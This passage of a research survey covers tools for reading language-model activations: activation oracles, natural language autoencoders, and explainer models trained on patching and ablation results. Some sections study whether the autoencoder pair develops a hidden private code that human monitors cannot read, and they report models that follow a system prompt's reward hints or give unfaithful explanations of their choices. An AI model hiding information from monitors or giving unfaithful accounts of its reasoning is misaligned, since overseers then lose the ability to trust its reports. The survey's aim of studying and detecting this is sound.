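*Building Better Activation Oracles* later made some of the fixes, using Qwen3-8B. It introduced AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure the effect of each change, with scores adjusted so that zero means chance. Every reader was trained on 50 million tokens, slightly fewer than in the original work. The original recipe scored 0.244.

Replacing Pan and colleagues' dataset produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310 on its own. The researchers considered the dataset low in quality, partly because many of its answers are hard to recover from the activations and partly because its questions concern the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning. To make the replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads one of the subject model's chains of thought, cuts it in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the text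 of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The correct answer is then something the subject model went on to write, which is better grounded than an instruction it may not have followed. The method still relies on Sonnet's guess that the activations contain the answer, and in some cases the subject model may not yet have determined its next step.

Using the subject model's own chains of thought for context prediction, instead of web text, gave a smaller gain, raising the score only from 0.244 to 0.274. Predicting the model's own next words should require more information about what the model is computing than predicting how a web page continues, which mostly requires knowing what the page has already covered.

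The choice of layers mattered about as much. Reading from layer 22, at 62% of the model's depth, scored 0.025 higher than reading from the middle layer. Supplying five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, raised the improvement to 0.05 and helped most on tests that compare two models. More layers lengthen the input and slow training. The researchers think a single layer at about 65% depth captures most of the gain.

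Finally, they doubled the injection strength. In the example with two numbers, this means adding $(9.6, -2.8)$ instead of $(4.8, -1.4)$, which gives $h' = (12.6, 1.2)$, so the saved activation outweighs the placeholder's own vector. They suspect that a stronger signal can help because a language model ordinarily spreads its attention over many tokens and seldom has to rely on one for the whole answer. The overall score rose only slightly, but the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%.

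With all the changes, the score was 0.435. The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low but a real improvement on the vagueness that Jakkli and colleagues complained of. The new dataset on its own made hallucinations worse, because a reader that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. Many of the AObench tests and the new training data concern chains of thought, so part of the improvement may come from that match. But scores rose on most of the individual tests, including some with little connection to reasoning. The team also trained readers on single narrow tasks, and these readers could match a linear probe but never clearly beat one.

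A simpler change, which requires no retraining, is to give the oracle more activations. On a test of explaining why the model is about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it read the text. Jakkli and colleagues had mostly supplied activations from about five tokens at such points, so their results may understate what the oracle could do with more.

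*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes this much further, using a recipe it credits to a 2026 paper by Choi and others. Activations from every layer of the subject model go into the matching layer of the reader, for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript. Each layer of the reader then receives vectors in roughly the format it normally handles, which avoids the mismatch that hampers untrained readers. The training data is also more mixed, with 37.5% on modelling the user, 37.5% on predicting web text and the rest on predicting the model's own replies and reasoning steps. But vectors from the earliest layers mostly encode their own tokens, so this reader receives the transcript in a form very close to plain text. A correct answer from it therefore reveals less about the later layers than one from a reader that gets only those layers.

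### The wording of the question

An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question for each of their secret-keeping tests and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. This is sound practice for a benchmark, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a wording this way.

The wording of the question can greatly affect an oracle's accuracy. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used an oracle to study whether a model has settled on an answer, to walk or to drive, before it reasons about the question. As a check, the researchers first gave the oracle activations from a stretch where the model had already written its choice, so the information was certainly available. Given the same activations each time, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to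 give?", 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

Because the last question names both options, picking one of the two words at random would give 8 hits on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten. The closed question may therefore have helped the oracle express what the activations contained, or it may only have stopped the oracle from replying that there was no answer. Jakkli and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they offered four possible reasons for a change of course. The oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens, but there were just 15 questions, so the gap is about three questions.

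Closed questions also have biases. Oracles built on Qwen often default to "No" whatever the question, so *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" across cases instead of counting the literal answers. This comparison is also less sensitive to phrasing. The order of the options can matter too, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses both "evaluation or deployment" and "deployment or evaluation", and averages the difference between the two words' scores over the two orders.

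Averaging over both versions of a question cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but it can't reveal that both are badly worded. To detect bad wording, *Committed Before Reasoning* recommends a positive control, in which each wording is first tested on activations known to contain the answer. If the oracle fails that test, its failure to find something elsewhere isn't evidence about the subject model.

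## Readers trained by reconstruction: natural language autoencoders and related designs

The question-answering readers learned from answers that came from sources other than the activation, such as an instruction, a dataset label or the neighbouring text. This limits training to the few kinds of question for which such an answer exists. No dataset pairs activations with full descriptions, because nobody can write a correct description of everything in an activation.

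In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic get around this by training a second model to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score the description by how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original. The two models together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted format, in this case ordinary text. The team notes that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar design in 2023.

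### The round trip

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, describes three copies of one language model. The first is the subject model, whose weights stay fixed. The second is the reader, which Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer. The third, the activation reconstructor, turns the verbalizer's text back into a vector.

Suppose the subject model is processing a history text that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", partway through the name of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The researchers save the last token's activation from a layer $l$ about two thirds of the way through the model. They scale it to a fixed length and substitute it for one token's embedding in a prompt for four or five text snippets describing the vector. A good description would mention Korean court history, the style of a chronicle and a half-finished name.

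For open models, the team suggests setting this fixed length to roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at layer $l$, which is much longer than an ordinary token embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. Activation oracles instead scale the activation to match the length of the vector already at the placeholder.

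The reconstructor has only the first $l$ layers because its target is a layer-$l$ vector. It processes the description inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its layer-$l$ vector at the last token into the reconstruction. The reconstructor never receives the original text, so everything specific to the activation has to come from the description.

If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ a description, the loss is

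$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, averaged over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The team first scales every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, discards any information in the length.

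### From borrowed summaries to reinforcement learning

The verbalizer and reconstructor work badly if they start as plain copies of the subject model, because the verbalizer has never been trained on a layer-$l$ activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 is given text snippets cut off at random points and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

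Claude has no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. They still bring the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to about 0.3 or 0.4. The verbalizer keeps their style of short paragraphs with topic headings for the rest of its training.

In the main phase, both models train on the same batches. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the true activation as target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because a slight change in its weights alters the probability of a word but not the word it wrote, so no gradient passes from the reconstruction back to those weights. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a higher reward when its reconstruction error is lower. If three descriptions had errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training would make the first more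 likely and the third less likely. The reward applies to the whole description, so training can reinforce a false sentence when the same description contains a useful one.

Another term, the KL penalty, measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, which helps keep the text close to readable English. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training. The NLAs in the paper ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

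### Working out an FVE

The measure compares the reconstruction error with the error of a system that always guesses the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

For example, a test set might contain two activations, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Their average is $(0.7, 0.1)$, and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the first and $(0.96, -0.28)$ for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.128. These average 0.104, so the FVE is $1 - 0.104/0.5 \approx 0.79$.

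The result depends on how spread out the activations are. If their average squared distance from the mean had been 0.2, the same errors would have given an FVE of 0.48. Scores from different models, layers or text collections are therefore hard to compare. FVE measures only distances between vectors, so an FVE of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the description is true, or that it covers 79% of what the activation represents.

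### A private code, or a copy of the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They worried that the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code (steganography), in which the words carry information that a human reader can't see. They also worried that the verbalizer might copy out the input text, which would let the reconstructor recompute the activation much as the subject model did. The first worry had some basis, because in early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

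To look for a subtler code, one carried by the exact wording or arrangement, the team altered finished descriptions and measured the drop in FVE. A rewrite that preserves the meaning should destroy such a code. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points each lowered FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing the description to two or three sentences and removing claims that contradict each other both lowered it a lot. Both of these rewrites remove content, so the drops aren't clear evidence of a code. The second result is still a problem for reading the text literally, because it suggests that contradictory claims help the reconstructor.

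Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and expected to find a private code. An outside model rewrote descriptions from 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite turned the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle between it and another conversation's reconstruction. About 5% of the rewrites turned it by more than 25% of that angle, and readers can't tell which ones from the text. Shuffling the individual words gave 15.2%, which Denamganaï attributes to a shared convention about word order. But shuffling also removes much of the text's ordinary meaning, so a reconstructor with no private convention would probably do worse on it too.

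Paraphrasing can expose a code only if the code depends on wording. Suppose the verbalizer wrote about Portuguese fishing villages whenever the subject model processed text about Latin American textiles. The reconstructor could learn that association, which would survive paraphrasing or translation into French.

Copying is harder to dismiss, because descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input. They can't copy all of it, since a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the team trained on activations from longer texts. However, the last few words may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an experimental NLA that takes in activations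 from 12 consecutive positions. (Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper.) The experimental NLA's descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, against 2.8 for the standard design. Quotation could therefore account for much of its score, although it did about as well as the standard design on most of their other tests.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Several people outside Anthropic have retrained NLAs since May, on models as small as the one used in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, an open reproduction. The most informative attempt is *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), by a team in MATS, a research training programme. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth as many documents and got an FVE of 0.70, close to Anthropic's 0.75, so the procedure replicates. The team then changed what Claude wrote for the warm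 start to see how much of the final text comes from Claude.

They first ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat this reliably, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. They also had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. The length limit probably explains this, since words that are the same for every activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

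For the main experiment, they instructed Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. After the warm start, the resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal version. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims against the text, it judged only 0.7% of them plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. The normal version's figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning, so the training made its descriptions less accurate while improving its reconstructions.

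These figures come from one small model, and Anthropic's own NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often. Even the false summaries were partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, which gave the reconstructor some accurate information. In a side experiment, the MATS team kept only the paragraph about the final token in each warm-start summary, and the resulting NLA still reached 0.67. *NLA thought anchors* describes a test on school maths problems in which the first sentence contributed most, so the final-token paragraph may not always matter most. But two NLAs with almost the same FVE differed tenfold in how often their claims were plausible, so a user can't judge from FVE whether to believe a description. Whatever accuracy these NLAs have also seems to come largely from the warm start, which relies on a model that read the text without seeing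 any activations.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a similar result from a single run on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. FVE more than doubled during reinforcement learning, from 0.185 to 0.413, but language model judges preferred the later descriptions to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

Denamganaï suggests that results like these arise because the loss rewards a description for pointing to the right activation, but never compares a true description with a false one of the same activation. To test this, Denamganaï changed a single claim in each of a set of real descriptions (from "trademark" to "copyright", for instance) and checked which version the reconstructor placed closer to the activation. The original was closer in 60.2% of comparisons across 35 conversations, with a confidence interval of 47% to 73%.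 When compared with descriptions of other conversations, the original was closer in all 320 cases. A one-word edit turns the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, which is small compared with the roughly 22 degrees by which it already misses the true activation.

The 60.2% may be too low, because the test assumes that the original description is true. If the verbalizer had written "trademark" about a conversation that mentioned neither trademark nor copyright, the reconstructor would have no right answer to prefer. Still, the geometric argument doesn't depend on this assumption.

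Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the philosophical version of the case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does. Similarly, you can identify a car by its number plate without learning anything about its engine. This limitation applies even when the description is accurate about the input text.

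The descriptions aren't arbitrary labels, though. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the released NLAs for four open models on word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The researchers did this arithmetic on the activations and gave the verbalizer the resulting vector, a kind it had never trained on. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word (here, "queen"), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. This often worked even when the third word's activation never produced the answer by itself. If the verbalizer had only learned private associations between false claims and activations, the arithmetic would be unlikely to work this well. However, single words are an easy case, and the result doesn't show how well a verbalizer describes a plan or a belief.

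### Steering with an edited description

Since the reconstructor accepts any text, researchers can edit a description and see how the edit affects the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found, using other methods, that the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 represents this rhyme before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentions a rabbit.

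The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edit}}) - R(z_{\text{orig}})$$

They then added this direction to the activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

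Using the difference should help because each reconstruction is imperfect, and errors common to both cancel out.

At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team puts the success rate at roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the team used an NLA for the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The weak result on Opus may therefore be partly due to reading the wrong layer.

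The team recognises a simpler explanation for the mouse. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have promoted that word. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, the user requested an odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one token in the system prompt and steered with the difference. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did, although the edit promoted no particular number. Small changes to the prompt alter how Opus responds, and the behaviour doesn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

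Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had stated that even numbers bring a penalty. The weaker reading seems safer because the steering vector comes entirely from the reconstructor, which would also produce one from a description written by a person. A successful edit shows that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that affect the subject model's behavior, but not that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly. The main support for that here comes from the earlier work on rhyme planning and the visible contents of the system prompt.

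### Reading more layers and training for longer

A standard NLA reads one layer at one position. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and noticed that it sometimes did better with activations from earlier layers. This happened with several models trained to hide a secret word, and with concepts injected at layer 12. They therefore built a version that receives 28 layers at once but reconstructs only layer 24. It found more of those secret words and injected concepts than the standard version, and did about as well or better on other tests. Adding a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier positions helped mainly with one test, estimating when a book was written.

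They also targeted false claims directly by having a language model judge, for the last 50 steps of training, reward claims that the text supported and penalise claims that it contradicted. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but the verbalizer lost some sensitivity to injected concepts. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the standard NLA named the wrong universities, while the supervised one gave a safer but less informative description, an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". A judge that sees only the text also can't check claims about the model's reasoning, so the reward doesn't directly encourage accuracy in those claims.

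In the original paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores on five tests rose along with FVE for three Claude models, though in some cases only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6). They concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs and found that every test improved over the first 100 steps, but not all kept improving. Detection of secret words and injected concepts improved for most of the 500 steps, while scores for dating books and for naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem fell even as reconstruction was still getting better. They suggest that a description has limited room, and that longer training fills it with whatever helps reconstruction most, which may push out things an auditor would want to know. If so, the best NLA for a given purpose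 may be one that stopped training early, and FVE wouldn't show when to stop.

### Cycle-consistent oracles and concept decoders

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. The name comes from machine translation, where text translated into another language and back should be close to the original. The warm start trained the model to answer questions about personas and predict nearby tokens, much like the training of an activation oracle, instead of using summaries by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a small angle between the original activation and its reconstruction.

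Chalnev found the output very lossy. Descriptions tended to keep the structure of a situation but change the particulars, so that a word problem about Alice giving away apples became one about Sarah giving away marbles. They were still distinctive enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. After an arithmetic expression such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly contained common numbers like 5, 10 or 12. The activations did contain information about the answer, since a linear probe on them recovered its first digit every time on problems of medium difficulty. But a wrong number in otherwise suitable text presumably made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Chalnev's explanation, which anticipates the later criticism, is that the training rewards text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and a good guess at the context does that whether or not it describes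 what the model has computed.

Predictive Concept Decoders, from Transluce, use a different bottleneck. The activation passes through a learned set of concepts, only a few of which can be active at a time, and a language model answers questions from the active ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this as forcing the answers to be mechanistically grounded. A researcher who doubts an answer can check which concepts fed into it, which neither an activation oracle nor an NLA allows. But someone has to work out what each concept means, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and information the concepts don't cover can't reach the answer. The language model could also still draw its own conclusions from the active concepts.

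### From describing to answering questions

An NLA's description may omit what a researcher wants to know, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried training verbalizers to answer questions. They took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on Pan and colleagues' questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned a plain copy of Opus 4.6 on the same questions, as well as copies that had first learned to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding an activation. This preliminary training is close to the context prediction that Karvonen and colleagues use for activation oracles, and it requires neither a reconstructor nor reinforcement learning.

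Every version that began as a verbalizer beat the plain copy. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did better than those trained further. The copies trained on preceding tokens often did about as well with less compute. Much of the benefit probably comes from training to turn activations into text of any kind, and the reconstruction reward probably adds little for this purpose.

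On a test about whether a hint had influenced the model's reasoning, copies trained on two or three million examples of preceding text tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. Simple rephrasings shifted the scores of all the question answerers by around 10%, and all of them confidently invented details. The team suspects that its single, narrow question dataset made both faults worse. For now, the team doesn't recommend an NLA as the practical way to build a good activation oracle.

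They do see an advantage in leaving the verbalizer as it is. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the subject model has inferred that the user speaks Russian, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle may answer yes for that reason alone. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked has had no such cue, although it may still have guessed from the context.

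## Training a model to explain its own computations, and whether it knows itself best

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict the results of experiments on a subject model, written as short sentences. In such an experiment, researchers might swap one activation for another and find that the subject model's answer changes from "France" to "Italy". Training on these results compares a description with what the subject model does. The training of question-answering readers and natural language autoencoders doesn't make this comparison, because the readers learn mostly from what a text contains and the autoencoders learn from reconstruction.

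They wanted to test the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list it among four core hypotheses of research on models' internal mechanisms. The hypothesis is separate from the question of whether activations contain privileged information, meaning information that nobody can get by prompting the model. An activation could contain a lot of this information and still be equally readable by any well-trained model.

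### Three questions with experimental answers

Li and colleagues call the trained model the explainer. The term fits better here than "reader", because one of their three tasks involves no activations.

In feature description, the explainer describes what activates a direction in the residual stream. If a direction $v$ is strongly present when the subject model processes "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". As in SelfIE, the researchers insert $v$ into a prompt in place of a word, but here they train the explainer to give the right description. The directions are SAE features for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and the target descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written feature labels.

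The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features they had held out, with a language model judging how close each description came to the published label. They also tested them on full activations, which the explainers had not trained on. No labels exist for those, so a second language model, the simulator, reads the explanation $E$ and predicts how strongly the direction will be present at each token $t$ of a text. The score is the correlation between that prediction $\hat{a}_t(E)$ and the true values:

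$$\text{score}(E) = 100 \times \text{corr}_t\big(\langle h_t, v\rangle,\ \hat{a}_t(E)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the subject model's activation at token $t$, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For "She flew from Paris to Rome", given the explanation "city names", the simulator should predict high values at "Paris" and "Rome" and low values elsewhere.

The second task is predicting the effect of activation patching. The subject model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers run it again on the same text, but at "Paris" they substitute activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The output may change to "Italy" or stay the same, depending on which token and layers they patch. The explainer receives the text, the location and the inserted vector, and predicts whether the output changes and what it will be. The researchers patch about a quarter of the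 layers at a time so that the output changes in enough cases.

Input ablation tests which parts of the input affected the subject model's answer. The subject model gets a multiple-choice exam question followed by a hint, such as "The answer is B". The researchers delete the hint and see whether the model changes its answer. The explainer reads the question and the hint, and predicts what the subject model would answer without the hint.

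The subject model stays frozen, and only a copy of it is trained. After training, the copy's outputs differ from the subject model's, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They think explaining the existing model is more useful than insisting on a stricter definition.

### Self-knowledge or a shared vector space

With Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model, the explainers scored as follows. The last column gives the dot-product similarity between each explainer's activations and the subject model's on the same text.

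| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) | Similarity to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 | same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
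| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | no explainer |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE, best of five scales) | 40.1 | 43.3 | same model |

On full activations, a trained copy of the subject model, Llama, scored more than twice as high as a trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of the same size. But Llama also scored twice as high as the trained Qwen when used without training, as in SelfIE, so much of the copy's lead must exist before it learns to explain activations. The most likely reason is that the vector is in a format the copy's layers already use.

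The two results for Llama-3.1-70B support this. Its vectors have more dimensions than the subject model's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts one kind of vector into the other. The 70B model scored 12.6 when the projection started out random, and 33.8 when the projection had first been trained to map the small model's activations close to the large model's own. The gain came from better conversion, since the large model had no more information about the small one than before. The higher score was still well below 49.7, but the projection was far from perfect, so this gap isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge either.

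Llama-3-8B is the most informative comparison because it is an earlier release with the same architecture and very similar training, and its activations are nearly identical to the subject model's. It scored only 0.4 points below the subject model's own copy on full activations, and slightly above it on held-out features. If a model had some access to itself that no other model could share, Llama-3-8B should have done noticeably worse. When Gemma-2-9B was the subject model, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on held-out features, well above the 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B's own copy.

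Li and colleagues conclude that the similarity between an explainer's activations and the target model's predicts how well the explainer does. They still describe the result as privileged access, which is fair if the term also covers closely related models. For feature description, though, a shared vector space seems enough to explain the scores.

It would also explain why the copy needs so few examples. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of those available, the copy reached 89% of its final score on full activations, or about 44 points. Qwen reached 46% of a much lower final score, or about 10 points, presumably because it uses many of its examples to learn to translate. Needing fewer examples is useful because labels are expensive. But the untrained model also scored roughly 44 when the researchers picked the best of its five attempts, so training at this stage has mainly removed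 the need to pick.

Some labels are vague or wrong, which limits how well these scores measure the explainer's accuracy. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than", but its published label refers to computational and algorithmic terms, so the explainer got no credit for describing it as marking comparisons or contrasts. A person examined 100 of the descriptions that had scored zero and attributed about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to vague or wrong labels. Patching and ablation don't have this problem because the right answer is whatever the subject model did.

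### When the vector matters less

For those two tasks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to explain their own computations and the other model's. An answer counts as correct only if it is right about both whether the output changes and what it becomes.

| Subject model | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Own copy | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
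| Qwen3-8B | Own copy, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Own copy | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Own copy, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

A copy of the model being explained won all four comparisons. Llama was the weaker explainer overall but still explained its own computations better than Qwen explained them, so general ability alone doesn't account for the advantage.

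A shared vector space can explain only part of this advantage. In a further patching test, Li and colleagues trained each model's own copy without the inserted vector. Qwen's copy fell from 64.0% to 59.9% and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%, but both still beat the other model, which did get the vector. So about half or more of the advantage does not come from reading the activation. Qwen's copy had its largest lead, 25 points, in input ablation, where there is no vector to read.

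I think the simplest explanation is that the copy can work out the answer itself. To predict which letter Qwen would choose without the hint, a copy of Qwen can answer the question while ignoring the hint and report the result. An outside model such as Llama has to learn from examples how Qwen tends to answer. This gives the copy a real advantage in predicting what Qwen would do, but it needn't involve any knowledge of how Qwen does it. The copy still needs training to use this advantage. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in roughly half.

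### The dispute over privileged access

In an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model on data about its own behaviour and a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it must be drawing on something that the data doesn't contain. They concluded that language models can learn about themselves by introspection, though they did not find an advantage in every setting. With GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, they found none on questions about the influence of a hint, where Li and colleagues later found a large one.

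Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than another model does without any introspection, because the two learned from different data or tend to learn different things from it. A better test would use another model that closely resembles the subject model. Llama-3-8B happened to fill that role in feature description, and it did about as well as the subject model's own copy. The objection still applies to the main patching and ablation results, which compare only Qwen with Llama, two models that are not closely related.

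Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, approached the question without training anything. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain each answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

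$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is $0.09/0.30 = 0.3$. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped the predictor more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access.

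The outsiders in this study had never trained on the subject model's behaviour. Two models can agree about a patient for different reasons, one because of age and the other because of chest pain, and an outsider that sees one answer can't tell which reason applies. The study shows that models' explanations contain information about their own criteria, but it can't show whether an outsider with enough examples would catch up. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

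Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They collected odd behaviours from realistic conversations and had an AI agent look for the cause of each by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrote in 26 of 30 responses that the call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

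Each experiment of this kind yields a claim that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge such claims, using 23,944 examples about each model. They trained each model on the examples about itself and, separately, on those about the other. On new claims about either model, that model did no better than the other one trained on the same examples.

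### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training on explanations can also change the behaviour that a model is supposed to explain. The labels describe the model as it was before training, so a trained copy could end up giving accurate accounts of a model that it no longer resembles. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, looked at what happens in that case. Their loss has one term for the explanations and another that keeps behaviour close to the original:

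$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(e \mid q) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(P_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the correct explanation for question $q$, and $P_0$ is the original model. The second term grows as the trained model's answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$ diverge from the original model's.

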